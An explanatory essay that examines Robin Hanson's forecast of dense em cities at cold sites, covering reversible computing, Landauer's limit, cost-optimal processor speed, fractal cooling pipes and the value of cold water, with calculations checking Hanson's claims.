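# Robin Hanson's prediction of dense em cities at cold sites, run on reversible computers

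## What Hanson predicted, and the ideas it rests on

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a future economy in which brain emulations do almost all the work. A brain emulation, or "em", is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that passes signals along in the same way. If the model is good enough, it behaves much as the original person would, and one can talk with it and persuade it to do a job. Hanson takes this technology as given, sometime within a century or so, and applies ordinary physics, engineering and economics to work out what would follow. (He has a master's degree in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, so the engineering is less of an excursion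 for him than for most economists.)

Hanson predicts that most ems, many billions and perhaps trillions, would live in a few tall, extremely dense cities. These cities would be near plentiful cold water or cold air, because their computers would give off a lot of heat. The computers would be reversible, meaning that their steps can be undone, so they would seldom erase information and would release much less heat per operation than ordinary computers do. Hanson calls his conclusions about the em era "educated and often weak guesses".

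### Ems, their speeds and their wages

Ems can run at different speeds, depending on how much hardware someone pays for. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson puts the plausible range at a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and over that range the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. His typical em is a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human mind, so it lives through about 2.7 subjective years in a day. In an earlier blog post, *Em City By Combo Auction*, he wrote that ems would run at such high speeds because employers would speed them up until a further doubling of speed much more than doubled the cost of computing.

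Ems are also easy to copy, which drives their wages down. If an em accountant earns far more than it costs to run, people will keep making copies until the extra accountants push the wage down towards that cost. Hanson estimates that once people have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities. Cheap ems also push humans out of work. In *Brain Emulation Economies*, a 2015 article for Angle Journal, Hanson argued that ems take over the economy quickly once renting one costs substantially less than human subsistence wages.

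At those wages an em's living costs are mostly the costs of its computer. Hanson expects kilo-ems on reversible hardware to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware. Energy and cooling would then be about half of an em's living costs, so a city that supplied them 10 percent more cheaply would cut the cost of running an em by about 5 percent. By comparison, the office electricity bill hardly affects where a firm locates its human office workers today. The factor of four leaves some slack, so a slightly expensive city would not necessarily lose all its ems quickly, but in a market this competitive it would lose business to a cheaper one.

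### Why the cities are dense

Hanson expects ems to crowd together because they gain from working near one another, as people in cities do now. Crowding concentrates the heat from their computers, but he thinks they can cope with it. If heat were all that mattered, it would make more sense to spread the computers thinly over the landscape and let the wind cool them.

Urban economists have long studied the gains from crowding. They often model the value a city produces as its economic activity raised to a power slightly above one. With an illustrative exponent of 1.1, doubling a city's activity multiplies its output by 2.14, so each worker produces about 7 percent more. Hanson applies this pattern to ems. He also thinks em cities would avoid traffic, one of the limits on human cities, because an em can attend a meeting in virtual reality while its brain stays in its rack.

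Readers commenting on an earlier post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked why ems would have cities if their meetings are virtual. One argued that cheap communication should encourage people to disperse. Another pointed out that companies such as Google already put data centres wherever power and cooling are cheap, such as near dams or in Iceland. Hanson answered that tightly clustered data centres are cities, that there would still be gains from physical interaction, and that there is a reason to cluster as long as communication is cheaper or faster over shorter distances.

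A meeting feels natural if a signal can reach the other party and return within the participants' reaction time, because nobody would notice a shorter lag. If a human's reaction time is 0.1 second, a kilo-em, which thinks 1,000 times faster, has a reaction time of 0.1 millisecond. Light travels 30 km in that time, enough for a round trip between two kilo-ems 15 km apart. Hanson gives the same 15 km figure in the book.

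Light in ordinary glass fibre travels about a third slower than in a vacuum, which cuts the distance from 15 km to about 10 km, before counting any delay from switching equipment. The distance also shrinks in proportion as ems run faster. At the vacuum speed of light, an em at human speed could meet comfortably with anyone within 15,000 km, which is most of the planet, while an em running a million times faster than a human would want its colleagues within 15 metres. The case for dense cities therefore depends heavily on the forecast that typical ems are fast. If they ran at human speed, delay would give them little reason to gather, and the readers who expected scattered data centres would have the stronger case.

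If every kilo-em in a city is to be within 15 km of every other, the city has to fit inside a circle 15 km across, with an area of about 177 square kilometres. Ten billion ems in that area would mean about 57 for each square metre of ground, so the city would have to extend upwards or downwards. In the chapter *Infrastructure*, Hanson expects both. He predicts that high rents near the centre will lead owners to build taller and deeper, and to use hardware that packs more computing into each unit of volume, even if it costs more per operation.

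### Cold sites, hot machines

These cities are hot, although their surroundings are cold. In his summary, Hanson describes ems living in "a few dense hot cities", with city heat driving hot winds up into tall clouds overhead. The pipes may bring in ice slurries and carry away water close to boiling, in which case, he notes, the em hardware is that hot too.

Hanson describes the interior of em cities in two ways. At the start of the *Infrastructure* chapter, he makes the simple assumption that em cities, like today's computer rooms, will keep temperature, humidity and vibration low and stable. A few sentences later, he allows that a city may contain temperatures, pressures and chemicals toxic to ordinary humans, who would then have to stay out of most of it. The near-boiling hardware is an extreme case of this second description, and he presents it as a possibility. These conditions would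 not trouble the residents, because they spend their time in virtual reality, where designers set how warm an office feels.

The fullest statement of the cold-site claim is in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey's review of the book for the magazine *Reason*. Bailey reports that Hanson expects em cities closer to the poles and beside the sea, because they need so much cooling, and that Hanson speculates that the first might emerge in Norway. Bailey also describes the insides of the cities as very hot. This is consistent with cold sites, because water that arrives near freezing and leaves near boiling carries off more heat per litre than water that arrives lukewarm.

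### From the blog to the book

Hanson was thinking about reversible computing well before he predicted em cities. In *Reversible Agents*, a paper for a 1992 workshop on physics and computation, he started from the result that a computer can take an input, compute and return an answer while producing arbitrarily little entropy, a measure of disorder. He then asked whether the same holds for an artificial agent that runs indefinitely, watches its world and talks with other agents. An em with a job is in nearly the same situation, and Hanson returns to the problem in the book, where ems on reversible hardware who have exchanged messages must coordinate to reverse them later.

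Hanson describes the city in *Em City By Combo Auction*, which is mainly about allocating space and utilities by auction. He imagines city centres full of computers running brains, where speed, density and bandwidth matter so much that cooling becomes crucial. Air cools the outskirts, water cools the districts further in, and perhaps molten salt cools the very centre.

Hanson joined the two subjects in 2013. In a March post, he forecast a switch to reversible computing after about 2035. On 9 November, in *A Future Of Pipes*, he described what this would mean for "future cities crammed with computer hardware". Half the budget would go on energy and cooling, and pipes would take up roughly half the volume. He also argued that cooling does not limit how large a city can grow, at least when there are big reservoirs of cool air or water around. That condition, near the end, is the post's only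 reference to cold sites, and the post does not mention ems. By 2016 he was predicting cities of ems, cooled by pipes and rivers of iced water.

### Entropy and the price of an erased bit

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would need about 20 kilowatts if it were only as energy-efficient as a brain. A city of ten billion kilo-ems would then need about 200 terawatts, roughly ten times the power humanity uses today. Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to use much less energy than brains do at the same speed, and a city this large could hardly exist without that saving.

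The physics behind that expectation begins with entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has one bit of entropy, and two such cells, which have four possible states between them, have two bits.

Erasing a bit means discarding it so that nobody can recover its earlier state. Ordinary computers do this constantly because their logic gates discard information about their inputs. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. When all four input pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits per use on average.

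That loss produces heat. Resetting a cell to 0, when it might have held 0 or 1, halves the number of states it could be in. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the number of possible states elsewhere must at least double. In practice, this happens when the cell warms its surroundings. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum heat in 1961, as American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017) recounts. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

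This amount is tiny, but it adds up over many erasures. American Scientist gives the example of a machine with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second, which would release about 3 kilowatts from erasure alone. At about 3 gigahertz, where chip makers stopped raising clock speeds around 2005, the same transistors would release about 9 watts.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to T, so it is 9 percent lower at the freezing point of water than at 300 K. But in a 1997 mailing-list thread called *the ultimate refrigerator*, Hanson maintained that there is "no particular advantage to erasing bits at lower temperatures". If there were, he argued, one could erase bits somewhere cold, run the process backwards somewhere hot, and gain energy on every round, which would be a perpetual motion machine. This is right as an argument against refrigerating a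 computer, because pumping the heat out takes at least as much energy as erasing bits in the cold saves. The argument is weaker where nature already keeps one place colder than another, as in a fjord. Hanson's cycle is then an ordinary heat engine, which no law of physics forbids, and the saving is real. But a 9 percent saving is a weak reason to move a city, so the case for Norway has to rest on how well cold water carries heat away.

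Landauer's principle still has critics, including the philosopher John Norton, who argues that it has no sound justification and that its proofs misapply statistical physics. The physicist Sean Carroll acknowledges the dispute on his blog, Preposterous Universe, but notes that experiments seem to be verifying the principle. According to American Scientist, two groups confirmed the limit in 2012. Another of Norton's objections is a bigger problem for Hanson. The theory assumes that molecular-scale processes can run without dissipating anything, but Norton objects that thermal fluctuations disrupt every process at that scale. Reversible hardware has to come close to zero dissipation but need not reach it. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a 2022 analysis by Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, in which a reversible computer always gives off some heat, but less the more slowly it runs.

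Computers in 2013 used far more energy per operation than the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. Hanson wrote that year that each gate operation in effect erased many bits. He guessed that the energy per operation would fall to the one-bit minimum in 2035. After that, the only way to reduce it further would be to erase less.

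## Why em computers would be reversible and run slowly

A logic gate erases nothing if it keeps its inputs. One standard design takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and running the gate again sets it back to 0. Hanson writes in his March 2013 post, *Slowing Computer Gains*, that saving the input along with the output turns any irreversible step into a reversible one.

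But the saved inputs pile up. A processor that performs a billion operations a second, and saves one bit each time, fills a gigabyte in eight seconds. Wiping that record would release all the heat the machine had avoided, and Landauer concluded that the idea was a dead end. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way round the problem. The machine runs the computation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards. The backward run returns every saved bit to its blank starting state without erasing it, so only the original input and the answer remain. Bennett called this uncomputation. It takes twice as long as an ordinary computation, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*. The memory also still has to hold the whole record until the backward run begins.

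### Bennett's 1989 scheme and its overhead

In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory needed by uncomputing intermediate states along the way. His scheme divides a long computation into segments and saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the machine's state, at the end of each. The machine can create or uncompute a checkpoint only while it holds the previous one. So it makes checkpoint 1, uses that to make checkpoint 2, and then uncomputes checkpoint 1. To uncompute checkpoint 2 later, it must first make checkpoint 1 again. This repeated work takes time but frees memory, and the machine can apply the same method to groups of segments, and to groups of groups.

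*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the general formulas. With k segments in a group and h levels of grouping, the machine covers k^h segments in (2k − 1)^h moves and needs h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints at once. For a computation of 1,024 segments, the numbers are as follows.

| Grouping | Checkpoints held at once | Moves | Moves per segment |
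|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2.0 |
| Two levels of 32 | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| Five levels of 4 | 16 | 16,807 | 16.4 |
| Ten levels of 2 | 11 | 59,049 | 57.7 |

Bennett's 1989 scheme is less efficient than Hanson says in *Slowing Computer Gains*. Hanson credits it there with a "clever fractal trick" that takes exactly the same time as the irreversible computation, with extra processors and memory that grow only as the logarithm of the running time. His own 1992 paper, *Reversible Agents*, instead summarised the scheme as taking time proportional to the original, with memory that grows as a small power of the running time. The version that saves the most memory takes much longer. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) gives its running time as the original raised to the power log₂ 3, or about 1.58, which is the bottom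 row of the table.

The "same time" claim probably comes from *Reversible Agents*, where Hanson sketches his own parallel version. It uses 2n processors for n levels of grouping, half of them computing forwards while the other half clear up. This is too few when there are many levels, because each extra level nearly doubles the work but adds only two processors. The work grows this fast because clearing a higher-level checkpoint means redoing and clearing everything beneath it. With three levels of 4, Bennett's schedule needs 5.4 moves per segment of progress, and six processors could keep up, but with five levels of 4 it needs 16.4 moves and Hanson's design has only 10 processors. Over long stretches, the number of processors has to grow as a power of the running time, which is much faster than a logarithm. Hanson called his analysis preliminary and hoped that others would re-examine it.

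Nobody has found a general method for making computations reversible without using more time or memory. Frank and Ammer (2017) conjecture that reversible machines cannot match irreversible ones in both at once, and they prove it for machines that can consult a certain kind of black box. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) still lists the general question as open. A reversible em computer would therefore do several times as many operations as an ordinary one, or need much more memory, or some of both. It would save energy only if the heat per operation fell by a larger factor than the number of operations rose.

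### Why slow switching saves energy

Each operation gives off less heat if the chip switches more gradually. A chip computes by moving electric charge on and off its wires. When a transistor suddenly connects a low-voltage wire to a high-voltage supply, charge rushes onto the wire, and about as much energy turns into heat as ends up stored on the wire. Running an ordinary chip at a lower clock speed does not reduce the heat per operation, because the pauses between these rushes get longer but each rush is just as abrupt.

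Younis's 1994 MIT doctoral thesis, *Asymptotically Zero Energy Computing Using Split-Level Charge Recovery Logic*, proposed spreading each transfer of charge over the whole clock cycle. The supply starts at the wire's present voltage and rises slowly, so the gap between them stays small. Engineers call this adiabatic operation. It saves energy because the heat a resistance produces per second is proportional to the square of the current. Moving the same charge in twice the time halves the current, which quarters the heat per second. The transfer lasts twice as long, so the total heat falls by half. The energy per operation is therefore proportional to speed, and the power, which is energy per operation times operations per second, is proportional to speed squared.

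Gradual switching works only if the wire's voltage, and so the old value of the bit about to change, is available to the circuit before the supply connects to the wire. An ordinary gate has already discarded that value. Younis's circuits recover it by computing the inverse of each step, and he maintained that switching this gradually requires reversible logic. He demonstrated the method with a working chip that multiplied pairs of 8-bit numbers.

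Hanson cites Younis for the rule that a gate run at half the speed erases half as many bits per operation. "Erases" here refers to waste heat, which Hanson expresses in bits of entropy by dividing it by Landauer's limit; the gate does not lose any data. The rule fails at very low speeds in real transistors because they constantly leak a little current, so a slower operation leaks for longer.

### The cheapest speed

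Slow processors do less work, so an em's owner has to buy more of them. Hanson worked out the best compromise in a note that he added to his pipes post on Overcoming Bias. Suppose that N processors run at speed s and produce value V = Ns. Each one costs p for the hardware and the space it occupies. Its power use is proportional to s², so energy and cooling cost qs² per processor, where q is a price. The total cost is C = pN + qNs², and the cost per operation is

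C/V = p/s + qs.

Running faster spreads the hardware cost over more operations but makes each operation use more energy. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −p/s² + q, is zero, which is at s = √(p/q). At that speed p/s and qs are both equal to √(pq). Hardware then costs exactly as much as energy and cooling together, and the minimum cost per operation is 2√(pq). (The post's last line prints this minimum as C/s, where Hanson means C/V.)

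With p = 4 and q = 1, the best speed is 2, and an operation costs 2 for hardware plus 2 for energy and cooling, or 4 in all. If hardware becomes four times cheaper, p falls to 1. An operation then costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 if the processors stay at speed 2, but 1 + 1 = 2 if they slow to speed 1. At the lower speed, the owner needs twice as many processors for the same output, and the cost per operation is half what it was originally, even though hardware is four times cheaper. For this reason, Hanson expects progress in hardware to bring gains more slowly once computing is reversible.

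The equal split depends on the machine running at its best speed. At p = 4, running at half or double that speed raises the cost only from 4 to 5, so an owner might not bother to get the speed exactly right. But energy and cooling make up a fifth of the cost at half the best speed and four fifths at double. The split also depends on energy per operation rising in exact proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of the speed, energy and cooling would be a third of the cost at the optimum. If the machine has to erase some bits whatever its speed, that adds a constant to the cost of every operation, which leaves the best speed unchanged but raises the share of energy and cooling above half.

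### Messages, observations and the reversing period

Ems have to erase some bits, because Bennett's method does not fully suit an agent that never stops working. *Reversible Agents* examines the extra resources this requires.

Hanson imagines a robot looking for food in a maze. It records each wall it touches, finds the food, and retraces its path, undoing each measurement on the way. At the end it knows that it has eaten, but not where, and it has erased nothing. If it wants to remember where the food was, it has to use up resources to keep that memory. So does achieving any lasting goal that is more orderly than the materials it started from. A builder can take down the scaffolding and recover the resources used for it, but can't do the same with the bridge, because the bridge is the goal.

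The problem is worse if the maze's walls move. When the robot turns back, its record no longer matches the maze, so it cannot undo the measurement and has to erase the outdated part. Hanson thinks the biggest problem may be that the world changes before an agent can reverse the thinking it based on its observations. The remedy is to quickly reduce observations to conclusions that will stay true for a while, and to undo the raw data immediately. For instance, when the robot reaches a dead end, it can back out right away, clearing its measurements as it goes, and keep only a tag at the entrance.

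An agent that runs indefinitely would eventually run out of memory for checkpoints, so in Hanson's design it compresses and erases one stored state every "grand period". A longer grand period means fewer erasures per step, but the agent must store more messages and observations until it can reverse them. The em would not experience this as forgetting, because one set of processors always computes forwards while the others reverse earlier steps to free memory.

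Messages between ems require less erasure than observations of things like the weather, because the other em can help reverse them. Two agents can store the messages they exchange and start their grand periods at about the same time. Later, each reverses the thinking that depended on a message, and together they "unsend" it, so neither has to erase it. In the book, Hanson calls the time allowed for this a "reversing period".

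If a message spends longer in transit than a grand period, the sender or the receiver always has to spend energy erasing it. Talking to a distant city would therefore use more energy than talking to a neighbour, which gives ems a small extra reason to live close together. Ems would also save energy by dealing mostly with one another in virtual reality, since messages from human customers and the physical world are not reversed.

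### How well the speed rule holds up

Younis derived his rule from electrical resistance. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley 2022) proves a more general version, which covers any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, including quantum ones. Thermal noise keeps putting the machine into wrong states, and correcting these errors releases entropy into the environment. As a result, the entropy per operation must be at least proportional to the rate of computation. Perfectly isolated systems can do better, with waste that falls exponentially as they slow down, but a computer in a hot, crowded city is far from isolated.

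Earley also supports Hanson's remedy of using many slow processors. In the case she thinks most realistic, dividing a machine into four times as many parts, with the same total heat, doubles its total speed while each part runs half as fast. She then considers a spherical computer that can shed only a limited amount of heat through each square metre of its surface. When its radius doubles, an irreversible machine can compute 4 times as fast and a reversible one about 5.7 times as fast, although each part of the reversible machine runs about 29 percent slower.

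Momentum computing is the most direct challenge to the rule that reversible computers should run slowly. Ordinary designs store a bit in a particle's position, such as which of two channels an electron is in. James Crutchfield and Kyle Ray, physicists at the University of California, Davis, also use the particle's momentum. Two particles can then pass through the same spot as they swap places and remain distinguishable, because they are moving in opposite directions. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* (2022) explains that such a device has to work fast, before contact with its surroundings scrambles the motion.

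Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated two superconducting designs for a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, and from which engineers can build any other logic. One design stores bits only by position, and the other also uses momentum. At about 30 kT of energy per operation, the momentum design was six times faster and made about a hundredth as many errors. At about 16 kT, it was seven times faster, with a tenth of the errors. The faster momentum gate still used nearly twice as much energy as the slower one, and even 16 kT is about 46 times the thermodynamic minimum for this operation.

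In Hanson's cost model, a device that runs six or seven times faster for the same energy has a q six or seven times lower. The best speed rises by a factor of about 2.5, the cost per operation falls by the same factor, and the equal split remains. That split would end only if energy per operation stopped depending on speed, because everyone would then run their processors as fast as they could. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computers since the 1990s, told Scientific American that these approaches were "still a long way from becoming a practical technology". The proposed circuits also need cooling to liquid-helium temperature, which would be awkward in a city where the coolant may leave close to boiling.

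In their October 2026 work, Thumann and Soloveichik accept the speed rule and ask how much erasing a machine should do when its memory and time are limited. If erasing a checkpoint takes less energy than one reversible move, the machine should erase every checkpoint. If it takes more, the best plan for a long computation is to repeat a fully reversible block and erase one checkpoint at the end of each. Suppose that an erasure takes as much energy as eight moves and the machine can hold four checkpoints. The best block then covers four segments with nine moves and one erasure, which together take as much energy as 17 moves. Erasing every checkpoint would take as much energy as 36 moves for the same progress.

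This is much like Hanson's 1992 design, in which an agent erases one stored state every grand period. But Thumann and Soloveichik also find that too much reversibility can waste energy. With eight checkpoints, and an erasure that uses as much energy as five moves, a machine that erases as seldom as possible may use more energy than one that erases every time. Slowing the clock reduces the energy used by each reversible move, while an erasure always uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit, so slow machines should use longer reversible blocks, though they would still have to erase something at the end of each one. Em computers would therefore be mostly reversible, and the unavoidable erasures would push energy and cooling a little above half the budget.

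Condon and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, point out that erasing a bit need not waste energy. A single particle in a cylinder can represent a bit, with the top half standing for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing a piston slowly down to the halfway point forces the particle into the bottom half, which erases the bit. The push takes work and releases heat, but letting the piston slowly back out recovers the work. The extra energy lost by pushing too fast cannot be recovered. The number of erased bits is therefore not quite the right measure of waste, although it remains a fair guide for a city whose coolant carries the heat away before anyone can reuse it.

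Condon and colleagues' results also complicate the case for doing everything in parallel. A circuit that computes the AND of 1,000 random bits and clears all its intermediate values can be built as a chain of gates, each passing its result to the next, which takes about 1,000 steps, or as a branching tree, which takes about 10. They prove that the chain's irrecoverable waste stays below a fixed amount however many inputs there are, while the tree's grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

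### Work that cannot be spread out

Some tasks cannot be split among many processors because each step needs the result of the previous one. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, 5 of which are spent on this kind of work. If the owner switches to processors that run a tenth as fast, the job takes at least 50 seconds, even with an unlimited number of processors. To finish sooner, the owner would have to run some hardware faster and hotter than Hanson's optimum.

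In *Slowing Computer Gains*, Hanson calls brain emulation "already nicely parallel", with memory spread out to match. He doubts that the need for parallel and reversible hardware will slow progress in brain emulation by much more than a factor of two, though he allows a factor of four for computing as a whole.

Neurons are slow enough to support Hanson's prediction, at least for typical ems. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a kilo-em's computer has about a microsecond to simulate the firing. At 100 megahertz, far below the speed of today's chips, that is enough time for 100 sequential steps, and the computer can simulate billions of neurons in parallel. An em running a million times faster than a human would have only a nanosecond, or a tenth of one step at that clock speed. Its hardware would have to run much faster than the cheapest speed, which would raise its costs.

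But neurons also have to signal to one another, and Hanson may be too optimistic about this. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, studied reversible processors driven by so little energy that they wander back and forth with only a slight forward bias. To exchange data, two processors must reach the meeting point at the same moment. One that arrives early cannot wait, because waiting is not reversible, and it will probably wander backwards. With a forward bias of 1 percent, a processor working alone advances one step for every 100 moves, but a meeting takes on the order of 10,000 moves. Earley finds that communication tends to "freeze out" in large machines.

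There are ways to reduce this slowdown. Earley calculates that with a bias of 1 percent, roughly one processor in a hundred can communicate at any time without slowing down, if the machine gives those processors a larger share of the energy. That might suit an emulation that computes for 100 steps between signals. The slowdown also disappears if each message arrives at an exactly predictable time, as Hanson assumed when he concluded in 1992 that communication could use little energy. Earley doubts that a large machine could keep such exact time by itself. An external clock could keep the processors synchronized, but it would also need power, which Thumann and Soloveichik leave out of their calculation.

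## How a dense city could be cooled, and what a cold site adds

Almost all the energy that a city's computers use ends up as heat, and some fluid has to carry it out. If a city doubles in width, length and height, it has eight times the volume to cool but only four times the surface through which coolant can enter, so each square metre of surface has to admit twice as much. A reader of Hanson's pipes post objected that a city's volume need not grow this way, since cities mostly spread outwards. But a flat city that draws coolant from its sides has the same problem, because doubling its width and length gives it four times the area to cool and only twice the edge. It avoids this only if every block can take in air from above.

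Heating a cubic metre of water from freezing to boiling absorbs about 418 megajoules, so removing one gigawatt of heat takes 2.4 cubic metres a second. At the efficiency of a brain, the city of ten billion kilo-ems would use 200 terawatts and need 480,000 cubic metres of water a second, more than twice the flow of the Amazon. If reversible hardware cut its energy use a hundredfold, the city would need 4,800 cubic metres a second, somewhat less than the flow of the Danube.

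### Branching pipes

Hanson expects em cities to push cool fluids past their hardware, much as people cool computers now. He writes on Overcoming Bias that he can imagine many compact new ways to make and move energy, such as thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but finds it harder to imagine new ways to move heat. To solve the surface problem, he proposes fractal cooling pipes, a branching network in which large pipes feed ever smaller ones until coolant comes near every point, with a matching network to carry the hot fluid out. According to Hanson, the share of the city that the pipes occupy grows only as the logarithm of its volume, so each doubling of the city adds the same extra fraction. The pressure needed to drive the flow grows the same way.

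The post links to a 1997 paper by Adrian Bejan, a mechanical engineer at Duke University. Bejan (2002), in *Constructal theory of organization in nature*, summarises the result for pipes that split in two at every junction. For a fixed total volume of pipe, smooth flow meets the least resistance when each branch is 2^(−1/3) times, or about 79 percent, as wide as the pipe that feeds it. If the space around the junction is also fixed, the best length for each branch is the same fraction of the feeding pipe's length.

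Hanson's logarithm follows from these two ratios. A pipe's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its diameter, so each branch has half the volume of its parent (0.79 cubed is about 0.5), and the two branches together have the same volume as the parent. Every level of the network therefore has the same total volume. If each of the smallest pipes serves a block of fixed size, doubling the city's volume adds one more level, which increases the fraction of the city taken up by pipes by the same amount each time. In smooth flow, the pressure lost in a pipe is proportional to flow times length divided by the fourth power of diameter, so with these ratios the loss is also the same at every level.

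But the flow in large pipes is turbulent. Water moving at one metre a second through a pipe a metre wide is going hundreds of times faster than the speed at which turbulence begins. Hanson says the logarithmic rule also covers turbulent flow. Bejan's 2002 paper does not discuss turbulence, and a simple scaling argument suggests that the rule fails for the largest pipes. Suppose a city doubles in every dimension while its pipes keep the same share of each cross-section. The water must then move twice as fast, which in turbulent flow takes about four times the pressure. If the pressure stays fixed, the speed cannot rise, so the pipes' share of each cross-section must roughly double, which is the original surface problem again.

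How much this matters depends on how much room the largest pipes need. In a city 15 km across and 1 km tall, giving off 200 terawatts, with water moving at 5 metres a second, the incoming mains need a total cross-section of about 96,000 square metres. Even if mains of that size ran all the way to the centre, with equal ones leading out, they would fill only about 1.4 of the city's 177 cubic kilometres, or less than 1 percent. Turbulence is therefore more of a problem for Hanson's formula than for a city of this size.

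The outgoing pipes could also heat the incoming water. In *City Travel Scaling*, a later post on his blog, Hanson discusses how animals' energy use rises with their size. If piping limits explain the pattern, he writes, evolution never found the more efficient designs that humans now know. Bejan explains it by heat loss instead. Arteries and veins run side by side, so warm blood heats the cool blood flowing the other way and the body keeps its warmth. He uses this insulating effect to derive the well-known rule that metabolic rate rises as about the three-quarters power of body mass. A city needs to lose heat, but with the same layout, cold water running beside near-boiling water would warm up before it reached any computers. The city would have to insulate its pipes or keep the two networks apart, and either would take space.

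A commenter on that post pointed out that if the pipes' share of the city keeps growing, even logarithmically, they must fill all of it once the city is large enough. A reply said this is true only if nothing but the volume of piping changes. Designers can also raise the pressure, for example, so the cost can keep growing logarithmically.

The objection is correct, but pipes would fill the whole city only if it were far larger than the Earth. If pipes fill half of the city 15 km across and 1 km tall, and the smallest ones serve blocks of one cubic metre, the city contains about 2^37 such blocks. Each doubling of the city's volume therefore raises the share taken up by pipes by about 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, pipes would fill everything only after another 37 doublings, when the city would have nearly 30 times the volume of the Earth.

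Hanson also argues that the economic gains from a larger city can outweigh the burden of extra cooling, because economic value grows as a power of activity and a power eventually outgrows a logarithm. With the illustrative exponent of 1.1, doubling the city raises output per em by about 7 percent. The extra pipes reduce the room for hardware from 50 percent of the volume to 48.7 percent, a loss of less than 3 percent. On these numbers, output per cubic metre keeps rising as the city grows until pipes take up nearly four fifths of the volume. Beyond that, the loss of room for computers outweighs the gain in output per em. Signal delay would stop a city of kilo-ems from growing long before it reached that point.

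### Would pipes fill half the city?

Hanson predicts that cooling pipes will occupy roughly half of an em city's volume. He infers this from hardware costing as much as energy and cooling combined. Equal spending implies equal volume only if nearly all of the energy and cooling budget is spent on cooling, and a cubic metre of pipe costs as much as a cubic metre of computer.

Suppose hardware costs 50, energy 30 and cooling 20. If pipes and computers cost the same per cubic metre, pipes take up 20/70 of the space, or 29 percent. If pipes cost two fifths as much per cubic metre, they take up half. Hanson may be right that compact power sources will need little room, but the city still has to pay for them.

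The share also depends on how tightly the computers are packed. For the mains described above to fill half of the city, its 200 terawatts would have to come from a slab about 16 metres thick, and each cubic metre of hardware would give off about 140 kilowatts. The philosopher Chamayou (2026), in *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital*, reports that some clusters built for AI already exceed 100 kilowatts a rack. A standard rack has a volume of about 1.5 cubic metres, so that is about 67 kilowatts per cubic metre. The em hardware would have to give off about twice as much heat for its volume. That is quite possible for ordinary chips but less likely for reversible ones, which give off less heat per operation and run slowly, so that the city needs more of them. The claim that the mains would fill half the city seems to be a guess that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

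Graphics cards are the closest real example. Chamayou describes the engineer Steven Woo's history of them, in which cards of the mid-1990s had no noticeable cooling equipment. Heat sinks, fans and copper plates then grew until they filled most of the card, even as the card itself got bigger. Water absorbs thousands of times more heat per litre than the air these cards rely on, so a water-cooled city might need much less cooling equipment.

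Chamayou's history better supports Hanson's broader point that cooling will stay expensive even when computing becomes efficient. Transistors ran much cooler than the vacuum tubes they replaced, and in the early 1990s makers of large computers switched to a cooler type of transistor when the old type became too expensive to cool. Each time, manufacturers packed the new components more densely until heat was a problem again. Similarly, in Hanson's model, when energy or cooling gets cheaper, owners of reversible hardware run it faster until the two parts of the budget are equal again.

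### What cold water is worth

Hanson gives no figures for the value of a cold site, but the main part of it can be calculated from the heat that water and ice absorb. Water absorbs about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms. Melting ice absorbs 334 kilojoules per kilogram, according to the technology news site IO+, so a slurry that is 30 percent ice absorbs an extra 100 kilojoules or so per kilogram.

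| Coolant, leaving at 100 °C | Heat carried per kg | Flow needed per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Water arriving at 30 °C | 293 kJ | 3.4 m³/s |
| Water arriving at 0 °C | 418 kJ | 2.4 m³/s |
| Slurry at 0 °C, 30 percent ice | 518 kJ | 1.9 m³/s |

A city cooled with near-freezing water therefore needs 30 percent less water than a city on a tropical coast. If cooling made up a fifth of an em's living costs, and cooling costs fell in proportion to the flow, the colder water would cut living costs by about 6 percent. In a market as competitive as Hanson expects, that saving could attract a good deal of business, but slightly cheaper electricity elsewhere could outweigh it.

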